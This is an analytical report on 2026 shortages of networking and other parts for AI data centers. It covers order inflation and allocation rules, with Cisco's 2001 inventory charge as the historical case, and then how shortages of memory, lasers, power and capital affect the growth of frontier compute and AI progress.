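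The charge for excess inventory was $2.25 billion, according to Cisco's annual report for fiscal 2001. That was more than a quarter of Cisco's product costs that year, excluding the charge. It covered both parts Cisco already owned and parts it had promised to buy. By July, Cisco had used $329 million of the reserve to settle purchase commitments, but $129 million of this came back as a benefit because the settlements cost less than expected. Cisco therefore seems to have paid about $200 million, or 61 cents for each dollar it had set aside for them. Even a binding order may not fully protect a supplier whose largest customer wants to renegotiate.

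Cisco blamed its losses on a sudden fall in demand. Erica Plambeck, an operations researcher at Stanford, thought they would have been much smaller if Cisco had recognized the duplicate orders, according to MH&L News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. She and Mor Armony modeled a manufacturer that sells through two distributors and doesn't know about duplicates. The manufacturer counts each duplicate as real demand, and when a customer cancels one, it counts a lost sale and concludes that customers are less patient than they are. Both mistakes can lead it to build too much capacity. In one example, capacity was 20 percent above the best level. Plambeck called the model "not very realistic", so the 20 percent isn't an estimate for Cisco or any real market.

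Shortages also inflated orders for other products, including memory chips in the 1980s and Hewlett-Packard's laser printers, according to *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002).

### The shortage of 2021 to 2023

The next major shortage began in 2021, when demand for electronics exceeded the supply of chips. Cisco's backlog passed $15 billion in the spring of 2022, a record at the time. To keep shipping, the company raised some prices, found new suppliers and redesigned hundreds of products around parts it could get, according to its 2022 annual report.

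As parts became available, customers received in a few months what they had ordered over a much longer period. Cisco's revenue rose 11 percent in fiscal 2023, to $57.0 billion, although new orders were already falling. In November 2023, Cisco reported that product orders were 20 percent lower than a year earlier and estimated that customers still had to install one to two quarters' worth of equipment. Revenue fell to $53.8 billion in fiscal 2024.

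Orders can swing this much even if every customer is honest, because customers keep more units on order when lead times are longer, as in the earlier example about Arista. Suppose customers use 10 switches a month and the lead time grows from three months to 12 over a year. They order 210 switches that year, 120 to replace what they use and 90 to cover the longer wait. If the lead time falls back to three months over the next year, they order only 30. Orders fall 86 percent, though customers use 120 switches in both years.

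Arista's commitments to suppliers followed a similar cycle. The portion due after more than a year rose to $1.53 billion in mid-2022 and fell to $33 million by early 2024, according to OpenCapital's *Purchase Commitments* (2026). These long-dated orders fell because parts arrived and lead times shortened, even as Arista's revenue grew by about 34 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. But some of the parts piled up. Arista's inventory roughly tripled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, while its annual revenue doubled.

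By this measure, Arista was less stretched in 2026 than in 2022. The $1.53 billion equaled 35 percent of its 2022 revenue. The equivalent amount was about 10 percent of expected annual revenue in March 2026 and 2 percent in June, because nearly all of Arista's orders were then due within 12 months.

### Why rationing encourages buyers to exaggerate

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows mathematically why a sensible buyer orders too much in a shortage. In its model, several identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output μ is less than total orders Q, a retailer that ordered z receives zμ/Q. Each missing unit costs the retailer p, and each surplus unit costs h.

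If supply were unlimited, a retailer would order enough to meet demand with probability p/(p + h), where p is the cost of a missing unit and h is the cost of a surplus one. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one, that probability is 90 percent. Lee and colleagues prove that retailers generally order more than this when a shortage is possible. A larger order gets a retailer a larger share of scarce output, and it causes a surplus only if supply turns out to be ample.

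For example, two buyers might each need 100 units when the supplier can make only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders.

| Orders from A and B | A receives | B receives | Orders above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 75 | 75 | 33% |
| 200 and 100 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 200 and 200 | 75 | 75 | 167% |

If only A exaggerates, it gets everything it needs and B gets less. If both exaggerate, each gets the same amount as if neither had, but the apparent shortage is five times as large. True demand exceeds supply by 33 percent in every row. A supplier that expanded to fill all 400 units ordered would have twice the capacity its customers need.

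The exaggeration may grow past 200. Once B orders 200, A has to order 400 to receive its full 100 units, and B then has to order 800. In their 1999 paper *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere find that proportional sharing may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that every buyer would be content to keep. A buyer can then justify ordering any amount above its real need.

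Long lead times distort orders even without rationing, because buyers treat a rise in sales as a sign of more to come. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. If 80 percent of an unusual rise in monthly sales carries over to the next month, orders swing about 1.6 times as widely as sales when the lead time is one month and about 2.9 times as widely when it is 12 months.

### Allocation rules that remove the incentive

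Uniform allocation gives every buyer the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they ordered. The supplier divides anything left over among the rest. In the example, A gets 75 units whether it orders 100 or 200. Cachon and Lariviere prove that buyers order exactly what they want under this rule.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to avoid uniform allocation, which can make their most important customer bear the whole shortage. If a large customer wants 1,000 lasers, a small one wants 100 and the supplier has 550, the small customer gets all 100 and the large one gets 450. Proportional allocation would give each customer half of what it wants.

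The rule also works less well if the buyers compete, because a part that one buyer takes is unavailable to its rival. Cho and Tang (2014), in *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition*, cite a finding that some buyers may then inflate their orders even under uniform allocation. This objection applies to cloud companies, which compete directly for AI customers.

People also exaggerate their orders when they have nothing to gain from it, as under uniform allocation. In *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022) tested the rules in a laboratory with participants who played retailers. According to Gürbüz, they ordered their true demand 45 percent of the time under uniform allocation and less than 10 percent of the time under proportional sharing. They exaggerated more as the experiment went on and reacted strongly to the latest cut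 in their deliveries. If real purchasing managers behave this way, order inflation should grow the longer a shortage lasts.

Another option is to fix each buyer's share in advance. A long-term supply agreement with set volumes does roughly this, since the buyer can't increase its share by ordering more during the shortage. But the buyer may still exaggerate its needs during negotiations.

Suppliers can also divide output according to past sales, as General Motors did with scarce cars. This makes inflated orders useless but gives buyers a reason to buy more before a shortage. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, find that suppliers gain and buyers lose, and that buyers lose more than the supplier gains when capacity is very tight.

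According to Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), no allocation rule that makes buyers order honestly also maximizes their combined profits. A rule that encourages buyers to exaggerate their orders may lead the supplier to build more capacity, which can help buyers who really are short of parts.

Limits on cancellation make exaggeration more expensive without changing the allocation rule. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount. A buyer that needs 100 units but first forecasts 200 can reduce the forecast only to 140 and then to 119, so it must pay for at least 19 units it doesn't need.

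### Signs of order inflation in 2026

No single figure can separate inflated orders from real demand, but several signs together give some indication.

| Sign of inflated orders | Evidence for it in 2026 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can cancel | Nvidia can cancel or change some of its supply agreements, usually at a cost | Arista's commitments are non-cancellable, and most of Lumentum's pump laser agreements are take-or-pay |
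| Buyers place the same order with several suppliers | Cloud companies use five to seven suppliers of fast optical components, up from two or three | A few large companies place most orders, which makes duplicates easier to detect |
| Buyers pay little in advance | Arista's deposits equal about 1% of its commitments | Nvidia has invested $4bn in two laser makers, and other customers are helping to pay for new equipment |
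| Stocks grow faster than sales | Arista's raw materials rose 41% in six months | The rest of its inventory, apart from equipment on trial, fell |
| Delivered equipment stands idle | Customers have yet to accept a large amount of equipment from Arista | Nvidia reports that every cloud's Nvidia systems are fully in use |
| Customers postpone or reduce orders | Telecom operators have slowed some orders because of high memory prices | AOI's largest announced module agreement dates from late November |

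Non-cancellable terms are the clearest difference from the duplicate orders at Cisco's distributors, but exaggerating an order can still be profitable under them. In the two-buyer example, suppose B has ordered 200 units and A must pay for whatever arrives. If A orders 200 instead of 100, it receives 75 units instead of 50 while the shortage lasts. If capacity rises to 400 before delivery, A is left with 100 units it doesn't need. Exaggerating is profitable when 25p(1 − q) is greater than 100hq, where q is the probability that capacity rises to 400.

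Whether a switch maker gains by exaggerating an order depends on how much of the switch's cost the item makes up. At Arista's gross margin of about 63 percent, when a part that makes up a tenth of the cost is missing, the maker loses about $17 of gross profit for every dollar the part costs. With a surplus part, it loses at most that dollar. Exaggerating the order is then profitable unless the chance of ample supply is above 81 percent. For a finished switch bought from a contract manufacturer, the gross profit is only $1.70 per dollar of cost, and the threshold falls to 30 percent. These thresholds are too high if the customer would wait for the switch. Still, binding terms should discourage exaggerated orders for expensive goods far more than for cheap parts.

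Arista could also survive a mistake like Cisco's in 2001. A charge of the same size relative to costs would be about $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth of Arista's cash and securities.

Today's largest buyers are much stronger financially than the carriers of 2000, several of which had to borrow to build networks and went bankrupt. But some AI developers and smaller clouds depend on financial help from their suppliers, as some of Cisco's customers did. Cisco had $800 million in outstanding customer loans in 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times, or about 4 percent of its annual sales. Nvidia's guarantees for customers' data centers could cost it up to $108.5 billion, about a quarter of its expected revenue for fiscal 2027. A guarantee costs nothing if the customer pays its bills, so the amounts aren't equivalent, but Nvidia's exposure is larger even relative to its size.

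The strongest evidence against a repeat of 2001 is probably that installed equipment is being used. Carriers had installed systems that could carry 40 wavelengths per fiber but could not find enough traffic to fill them. In 2026, cloud companies could still rent out nearly all the accelerators they had. In July, however, Lee and Tu (2026) reported in *Meta compute plan revives AI bubble worries, but server suppliers stay upbeat* that Meta was preparing to sell excess AI computing power, which may mean that it had bought more than it needed. If other companies rent the surplus, the equipment is still in use, and Meta's purchases overstated only its own demand. Server suppliers told Lee and Tu that they saw no sign of cloud customers reducing orders.

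The evidence is better for early ordering than for duplicate ordering. *Capacity reservations and inventory buildup reshape component makers' 3Q26 outlook* (Tu, 2026) reports that customers' reservations and growing stocks were affecting component makers' plans in July, while shortages had not eased as expected. The proposed US ban on new Chinese optical modules gave buyers another reason to order early. *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) suggested that it might be time to stock up. Buying ahead of a ban would raise module sales in 2026 and lower them in later years.

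It is hard to tell from suppliers' public statements how much over-ordering they see. The long-term agreements that reassured Lumentum's management are weak evidence of real demand, since component makers also had such agreements in 2000. Arista's warning that near-term revenue may reflect earlier commitments is more informative, because it gives investors a reason for caution. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, argues more generally that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

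Order inflation is therefore most likely for memory, small chips and other inexpensive parts that can delay an expensive machine if they are missing. It is less likely for lasers that customers have signed multi-year agreements to buy and helped to finance, although those customers may still have misjudged their own needs. Optical modules are harder to assess because buyers use so many suppliers. If buyers have placed duplicate orders, some module makers should see customers cut or postpone orders as soon as a competitor delivers in full.

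## What parts shortages do to the growth of frontier compute

Some buyers may have exaggerated their orders in 2026, but many networking parts were truly scarce. AI compute still grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The shortages therefore didn't stop the growth of frontier compute, though they may have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. How much lower depends on what else was scarce, and on whether suppliers are only running late or falling further behind each year.

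### How fast AI compute is growing

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of AI compute. It usually measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), *AI data centers* and *Data Insights*.

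| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Compute of all AI chips sold so far | about 3× | 2025 |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Compute in the largest data center | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data center | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
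| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to 2026 |

Growth in the total stock of AI compute would slow slightly even without a shortage, so a small slowdown is not evidence that parts are scarce. By Epoch's estimates, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would then grow by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, compared with 3 in 2025.

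Epoch AI also found some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had reported no revenue from its new Rubin chips by July 2026, but it reported $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems in the following quarter.

However, Epoch AI's sales data can't show whether network shortages leave chips unused. *AI Chip Sales* tries to count chips that are ready for installation, which may not yet be running. If a shortage of switches or modules delays installation, the number of chips sold stays the same but fewer are in use. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

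The little evidence on installation times suggests they fell during 2025. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to bring new hardware into use, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. This evidence predates the worst shortages of 2026. Epoch's estimates of chip sales have ranges that mostly span a factor of two, so a network shortage could delay every cluster by three months without the delay showing in the totals.

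### The scarcest input after substitution

Usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link in a chain of chips, memory, energy and interconnects, according to a teaching page from Stanford. This is a good first approximation, but the slowest-growing input isn't always the scarcest. An input that starts out plentiful can grow slowly for years before it limits anything, and builders can change how much of each input they need.

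If a builder has a supply S of some input and each accelerator needs an amount a of it, the builder has enough of that input for S/a accelerators. The number of accelerators the builder can bring into use is the smallest S/a among all inputs, after reducing each a as far as is practical.

Suppose a company has 1.2 million accelerators, power for 1.1 million and 6 million optical modules. In a three-tier network that uses six modules per accelerator, it has enough modules for only 1 million accelerators. If it switches to eight two-tier planes, which use four modules per accelerator, it has enough for 1.5 million. Power then becomes the limit, so the redesign raises the company's working compute by 10 percent, to 1.1 million accelerators, and buying more modules would not raise it further.

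Lambda, an American cloud company, recently made such a substitution at a large site in Quebec. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company connected more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs with 144-port switches that use co-packaged optics. Two tiers of such switches can connect up to 144²/2 = 10,368 GPUs at full speed. In that design, three of the four link ends per GPU are on switches, so if Lambda used it, the company avoided about three plug-in modules per GPU, or some 30,000 in total. The cluster is still small by frontier standards, and the switches need the high-power lasers that Lumentum was struggling to supply.

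A company can also rent a finished cluster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX's AI division for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic got a working network without waiting for parts, but the deal did not add to the world's total compute.

Networking also differs from most other inputs because an accelerator can do useful work with less of it, but produces nothing without power or memory. A 20 percent shortage of modules should therefore reduce useful compute by less than 20 percent, while a 20 percent shortage of power reduces it by nearly 20 percent.

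### When the other limits should ease

Packaging was the main limit on accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging places an accelerator's processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon, and TSMC didn't have enough machines to do this. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and HBM became the tighter limit.

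Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but HBM had few other buyers left to outbid. Epoch expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Processor wafers should also become scarcer as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

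Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the United States to add power fast enough and thinks memory and processor production are greater limits, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unsigned summary of his views. The power capacity of the largest sites has more than doubled each year, which is consistent with his view. But a company needs power at a particular site on a particular date, so there can be local delays even when the national total is sufficient.

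Opinions differ most about how much money limits growth. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives of CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, described capital as the primary bottleneck. These companies borrow heavily to buy GPUs, so they are more exposed to a shortage of capital than the strongest AI developers.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed roughly that much in debt: about $35 billion for Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five sites.

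The interest rates show that lenders saw some risk. They charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the TPU debt, for which Broadcom promised to cover some losses, and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion without this promise. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, which explains part of the difference. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so a parts shortage would delay some of Anthropic's borrowing along with its compute.

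One successful borrower doesn't show that the whole industry can keep raising money at this rate. In June, Epoch projected that five large cloud companies' combined capital spending would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings or outside funding to keep expanding at the same pace.

| Input | When it limited growth most | When it should ease |
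|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Eased during 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | From 2025 | After 2027 |
| 3-nanometer processor wafers | Probably from 2026 or 2027 | No clear date |
| Lasers for optical links | From 2025 | From 2028, when new plants start production |
| Memory for switches and servers | From 2026 | 2027 for flash by TrendForce's forecast, late 2028 by HPE's |
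| Very large data centers | Late 2026 to late 2027 | Late 2027 and early 2028 |
| Money | Smaller clouds first | Depends on AI revenue |

Lasers and HBM should both remain scarce through 2027, so extra lasers that year would mainly improve the networks connecting accelerators that companies can already get. They would add few accelerators unless memory makers also increased output. It is harder to predict which constraint will limit growth most in 2028, because several new factories and data centers are due to open within months of each other and any of them could be late.

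### Accelerators waiting for parts, power or buildings

Companies have described having chips they couldn't use until power and buildings were ready. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast that November because an outside developer was late delivering a data center.

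There is no comparable public case for networking parts. A Korean headline from August 2026 claims that GPUs are piling up with nothing to connect them, but 권 names no cluster or company where this happened. The closest case is the AOI customer that couldn't use its optical modules because it lacked switches. AOI didn't report that this customer had idle accelerators, and the modules were a slow type that frontier clusters rarely use.

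The lack of public reports of idle clusters is only weak evidence that network shortages are harmless. A cloud company has little reason to tell investors that it bought expensive chips without the parts to connect them. It may also schedule chip deliveries to match its supply of modules, so that the shortage reduces its chip orders rather than leaving chips idle. Or it may move parts from a less important site, so that the delay affects office computing or a smaller customer. Still, power shortages are just as embarrassing, and executives have discussed those openly. If missing network parts had idled many large clusters for months, someone would probably have said so.

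A general shortage of compute is much better documented. Anthropic's server capacity wasn't keeping up with demand in April 2026, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Hourly GPU rental prices also rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Neither fact shows which input is scarce, because a shortage of memory, power or lasers would affect customers in the same way.

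### A delay or slower growth

A shortage can postpone growth by a fixed amount of time or lower the rate of growth. The difference between these two effects is small at first but becomes very large. In the table, compute starts at 1 and would triple every year without a shortage.

| Years after the start | No shortage | Six-month delay | Growth falls to doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
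| 2 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 15.6 | 8.0 |

A six-month delay keeps compute 42 percent below the trend, since 1 − 3^(−0.5) = 0.42. If growth instead falls from tripling to doubling each year, the trend is 1.5 times actual compute after one year and 3.4 times after three. Developers then need about 21 extra months to reach the trend's three-year level. For the first 16 months, slower growth reduces compute less than the delay does, so early data on a shortage can easily mislead people about which will do more damage later.

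In Lumentum's figures, the gap between demand and supply for EMLs stayed at about 30 percent while output grew, which is equivalent to a fixed delay. If the world's compute were held back by the same proportion while growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about three and a half months behind. The true delay from the EML shortage is probably shorter, because builders can use CW lasers and other designs.

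Makers of optical modules are expanding fast enough to keep up with the growth of compute. Epoch estimates that AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending on chips to grow by about 68 percent a year. If modules kept a constant share of a cluster's cost, their sales would need to grow at the same rate. Bank of America expected them to double in 2026. Some of this growth may reflect larger clusters, which need more modules per accelerator, but the forecast doesn't suggest that the industry is falling further behind each year.

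A memory shortage is more likely to slow the growth of compute. By the earlier rough estimate, AI buyers could increase their memory purchases by 65 percent in the first year, but only 35 percent in the third, as they ran out of other buyers to displace. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the memory needed per unit of compute would have to fall by a third in the first year and by almost half in the third. Chip designers have been increasing the memory on each accelerator. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the H200. Designers could probably reverse this for some uses, but a model that doesn't fit in memory runs slowly however fast the processor is.

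The largest data centers show a third pattern, in which growth pauses and then catches up with the trend. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is the largest known site. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Epoch's trend line reaches about 3.8 million by September 2027, two and a half times the size of Colossus 2. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would put the largest site only three or four months behind the trend.

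Epoch based these dates on satellite images, permits and company announcements, so the pause reflects construction schedules and doesn't point to a shortage of network parts. It gives suppliers some time, but lasers and switches for a site that opens in January 2028 need to arrive in 2027, before Lumentum's new plant can contribute. If network parts limit any of the largest clusters, they will most likely be the ones planned for that winter.

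### Limits that more parts can't remove

Even with unlimited parts, a training run can become too large to divide efficiently. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months on the hardware of that time.

A larger run needs more GPUs to finish on time, and each GPU then gets a smaller piece of every calculation. The arithmetic in a piece depends on its volume, while the data the GPU must exchange depends on its surface. Halving each side of a cube-shaped piece cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by a factor of only four. As the pieces shrink, moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

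Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that this would begin to matter at about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the size of the largest training run at the time. Beyond that size, adding GPUs still helps, but each one does less work. By their estimate, utilization (the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that the run uses) falls no faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of GPUs. At that fastest rate, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization and do four times as much work. Faster links between servers could raise the threshold to about 10^30 operations, so up to that size the limit still depends partly on networking parts.

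The second limit comes from latency, the minimum time that even a tiny exchange or calculation takes. A model has to process its layers in order and finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 blocks of layers, four unavoidable waits per block and 9 microseconds per wait, which means each batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months contain about 2.2 billion such intervals. At 4 million tokens (pieces of words) per batch, the model can train on at most 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. Under a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 operations. This agrees with their estimate of roughly 10^31. Adding more GPUs, switches or lasers cannot raise this limit, because the extra hardware would sit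 idle.

Both estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The limits rise with the square of the batch size and fall with the square of the number of layers, so tripling the batch size would permit a run nine times as large. Under optimistic assumptions about batches and model shapes, the first limit could rise about a thousandfold. Bergsma and colleagues later found, in *Power Lines* (2025), that the largest useful batch grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on model size. That favors the smaller models, trained on more data, that many developers now prefer.

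Hardware has also changed. The limit of 10^28 applied to servers with eight GPUs and much slower links between servers, but Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 GPUs at scale-up speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph said this kind of change would raise the limit.

They expected training runs to reach the first limit in about three years, around the end of 2027, if compute per run kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Progress toward it has been slower, at least at Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Those models used at most a hundredth of the compute at the limit.

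Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Epoch's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year may therefore be too high for recent years. Epoch notes that it has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the Colossus 2 data center could do 10^26 operations in about a day and 10^28 in a little over three months. A developer could reach the first limit with one existing site if it used the whole site for a single run. Developers haven't done so, which suggests that they have found better uses for most of their compute.

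### Training across several sites

A developer that can't fit a training run into one data center can divide it between two or more. Data parallelism suits this best, because the sites only have to combine their gradients once per batch. A signal takes about 2 milliseconds to travel 400 kilometers through fiber, which hardly matters when each batch takes several seconds.

The amount of data matters more. A model with 2 trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient has 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits, of gradients. Exchanging these gradients between two sites in one second after every batch takes 80 optical channels of 400 gigabits per second in each direction. Each channel needs a long-distance module at both ends, and these modules use the narrow-linewidth lasers that Lumentum had sold out of.

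Low-communication training reduces this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. In an experiment with eight groups of machines, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the two sites in the example exchange data every 500 batches and each batch takes ten seconds, a single 400-gigabit channel would be enough. Each exchange would take 80 seconds, or 1.6 percent of the training time.

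The method needs fewer of the parts used between data centers, such as pump lasers, narrow-linewidth lasers and long fiber routes. It doesn't reduce the number of modules inside each building, where the accelerators still exchange data constantly. A developer could reduce that number too by treating every rack as a separate site, but averaging the copies of the model works less well as their number grows, because they drift further apart. DiLoCo's first experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models.

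In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters spread over several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale. Arista's sales of scale-across equipment suggest this is changing. For now, most developers seem to prefer a fast link between sites to a training method that might produce a slightly worse model, even though parts for the link are scarce.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

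Many accelerators do work that needs no cluster-wide network. In inference, when a trained model answers users, one copy of the model usually fits on a few accelerators or a rack, and copies can serve different users without exchanging data. A company can therefore run 100,000 inference accelerators as thousands of small groups, each with a fast internal network and modest links to the outside.

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is a form of inference, so separate groups of accelerators can work on different tasks. Each group sends short pieces of text to a central training cluster and receives updated copies of the model. A 140-gigabyte update, enough for a model with 70 billion parameters, takes less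 than three seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. The groups can be in different data centers and can keep working with a slightly outdated model while the new one arrives.

Inference relies more than training on the connections within a rack. Large models are often split into many specialized parts, called experts, on different accelerators, and every token has to travel to the right ones. This makes scale-up links, copper cables and memory more important than long-reach optical modules are for inference. A company short of modules can connect its training cluster first and use the remaining accelerators for inference or reinforcement learning. Network shortages therefore do less harm than they would have in 2023, when developers used little compute for reinforcement learning.

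Operations per second also understate the growth in inference capacity. *AI chips* describes an index Epoch AI developed that takes memory and communication between chips into account. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second grew 2.6-fold. Newer accelerators have much better memory and scale-up links, so the capacity to run agents grew quickly even while memory and optics were scarce.

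### From compute to capability

Less compute slows AI progress, but probably not in proportion. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and model designs, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute.

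*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a year later a developer would need only a sixth as much compute to train an equally capable model. If the developer also triples its training compute each year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year. A six-month hardware delay would lower effective compute by a factor of 1.7, which the developer would make up in a little over two months at that growth rate.

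A six-month delay in hardware sets progress back by two to six months. The low end assumes that researchers find better algorithms just as quickly with less compute, and the high end assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. Kaplan's description of compute as a research resource suggests that the low end is too optimistic.

The same reasoning applies if growth in compute falls from tripling to doubling each year. If algorithmic progress is unchanged, effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 18-fold, a slowdown of 14 percent measured in orders of magnitude per year. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the slowdown is 37 percent. After about a year and a half, even the smaller slowdown would cause a greater loss than a six-month delay.

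These figures are based on the simplifying assumption that algorithms and hardware are separate factors that multiply. Some better methods work only in large models, so a developer short of compute can't benefit from them fully. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so a shortage of inference compute could slow the search for better algorithms even if the large training runs have all the accelerators they need.

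### What forecasters expect

Networking parts are not the main limit on frontier compute in any prominent forecast. Yu comes closest, ranking optical links equally with other inputs. Patel ranks memory and processor production first. Epoch's analysis of chip components reaches a similar conclusion for the next few years, but it leaves out networking equipment, so it can't show that networking matters less.

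Epoch's *Trends in AI* suggests that growth in chips and training compute can continue through 2030. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch is more cautious about what happens when the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

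In the newsletter's example, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, so their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than world production. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. But it expects no sudden "wall", because chips would keep improving and even constant spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

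Parts shortages could bring that point much closer. If scarce memory or lasers slowed the growth of world compute from tripling to doubling each year while the two developers still quadrupled theirs, their share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in two years instead of five. During those two years, the shortage would barely slow the growth of frontier compute, because smaller developers and other users would bear nearly all of it.
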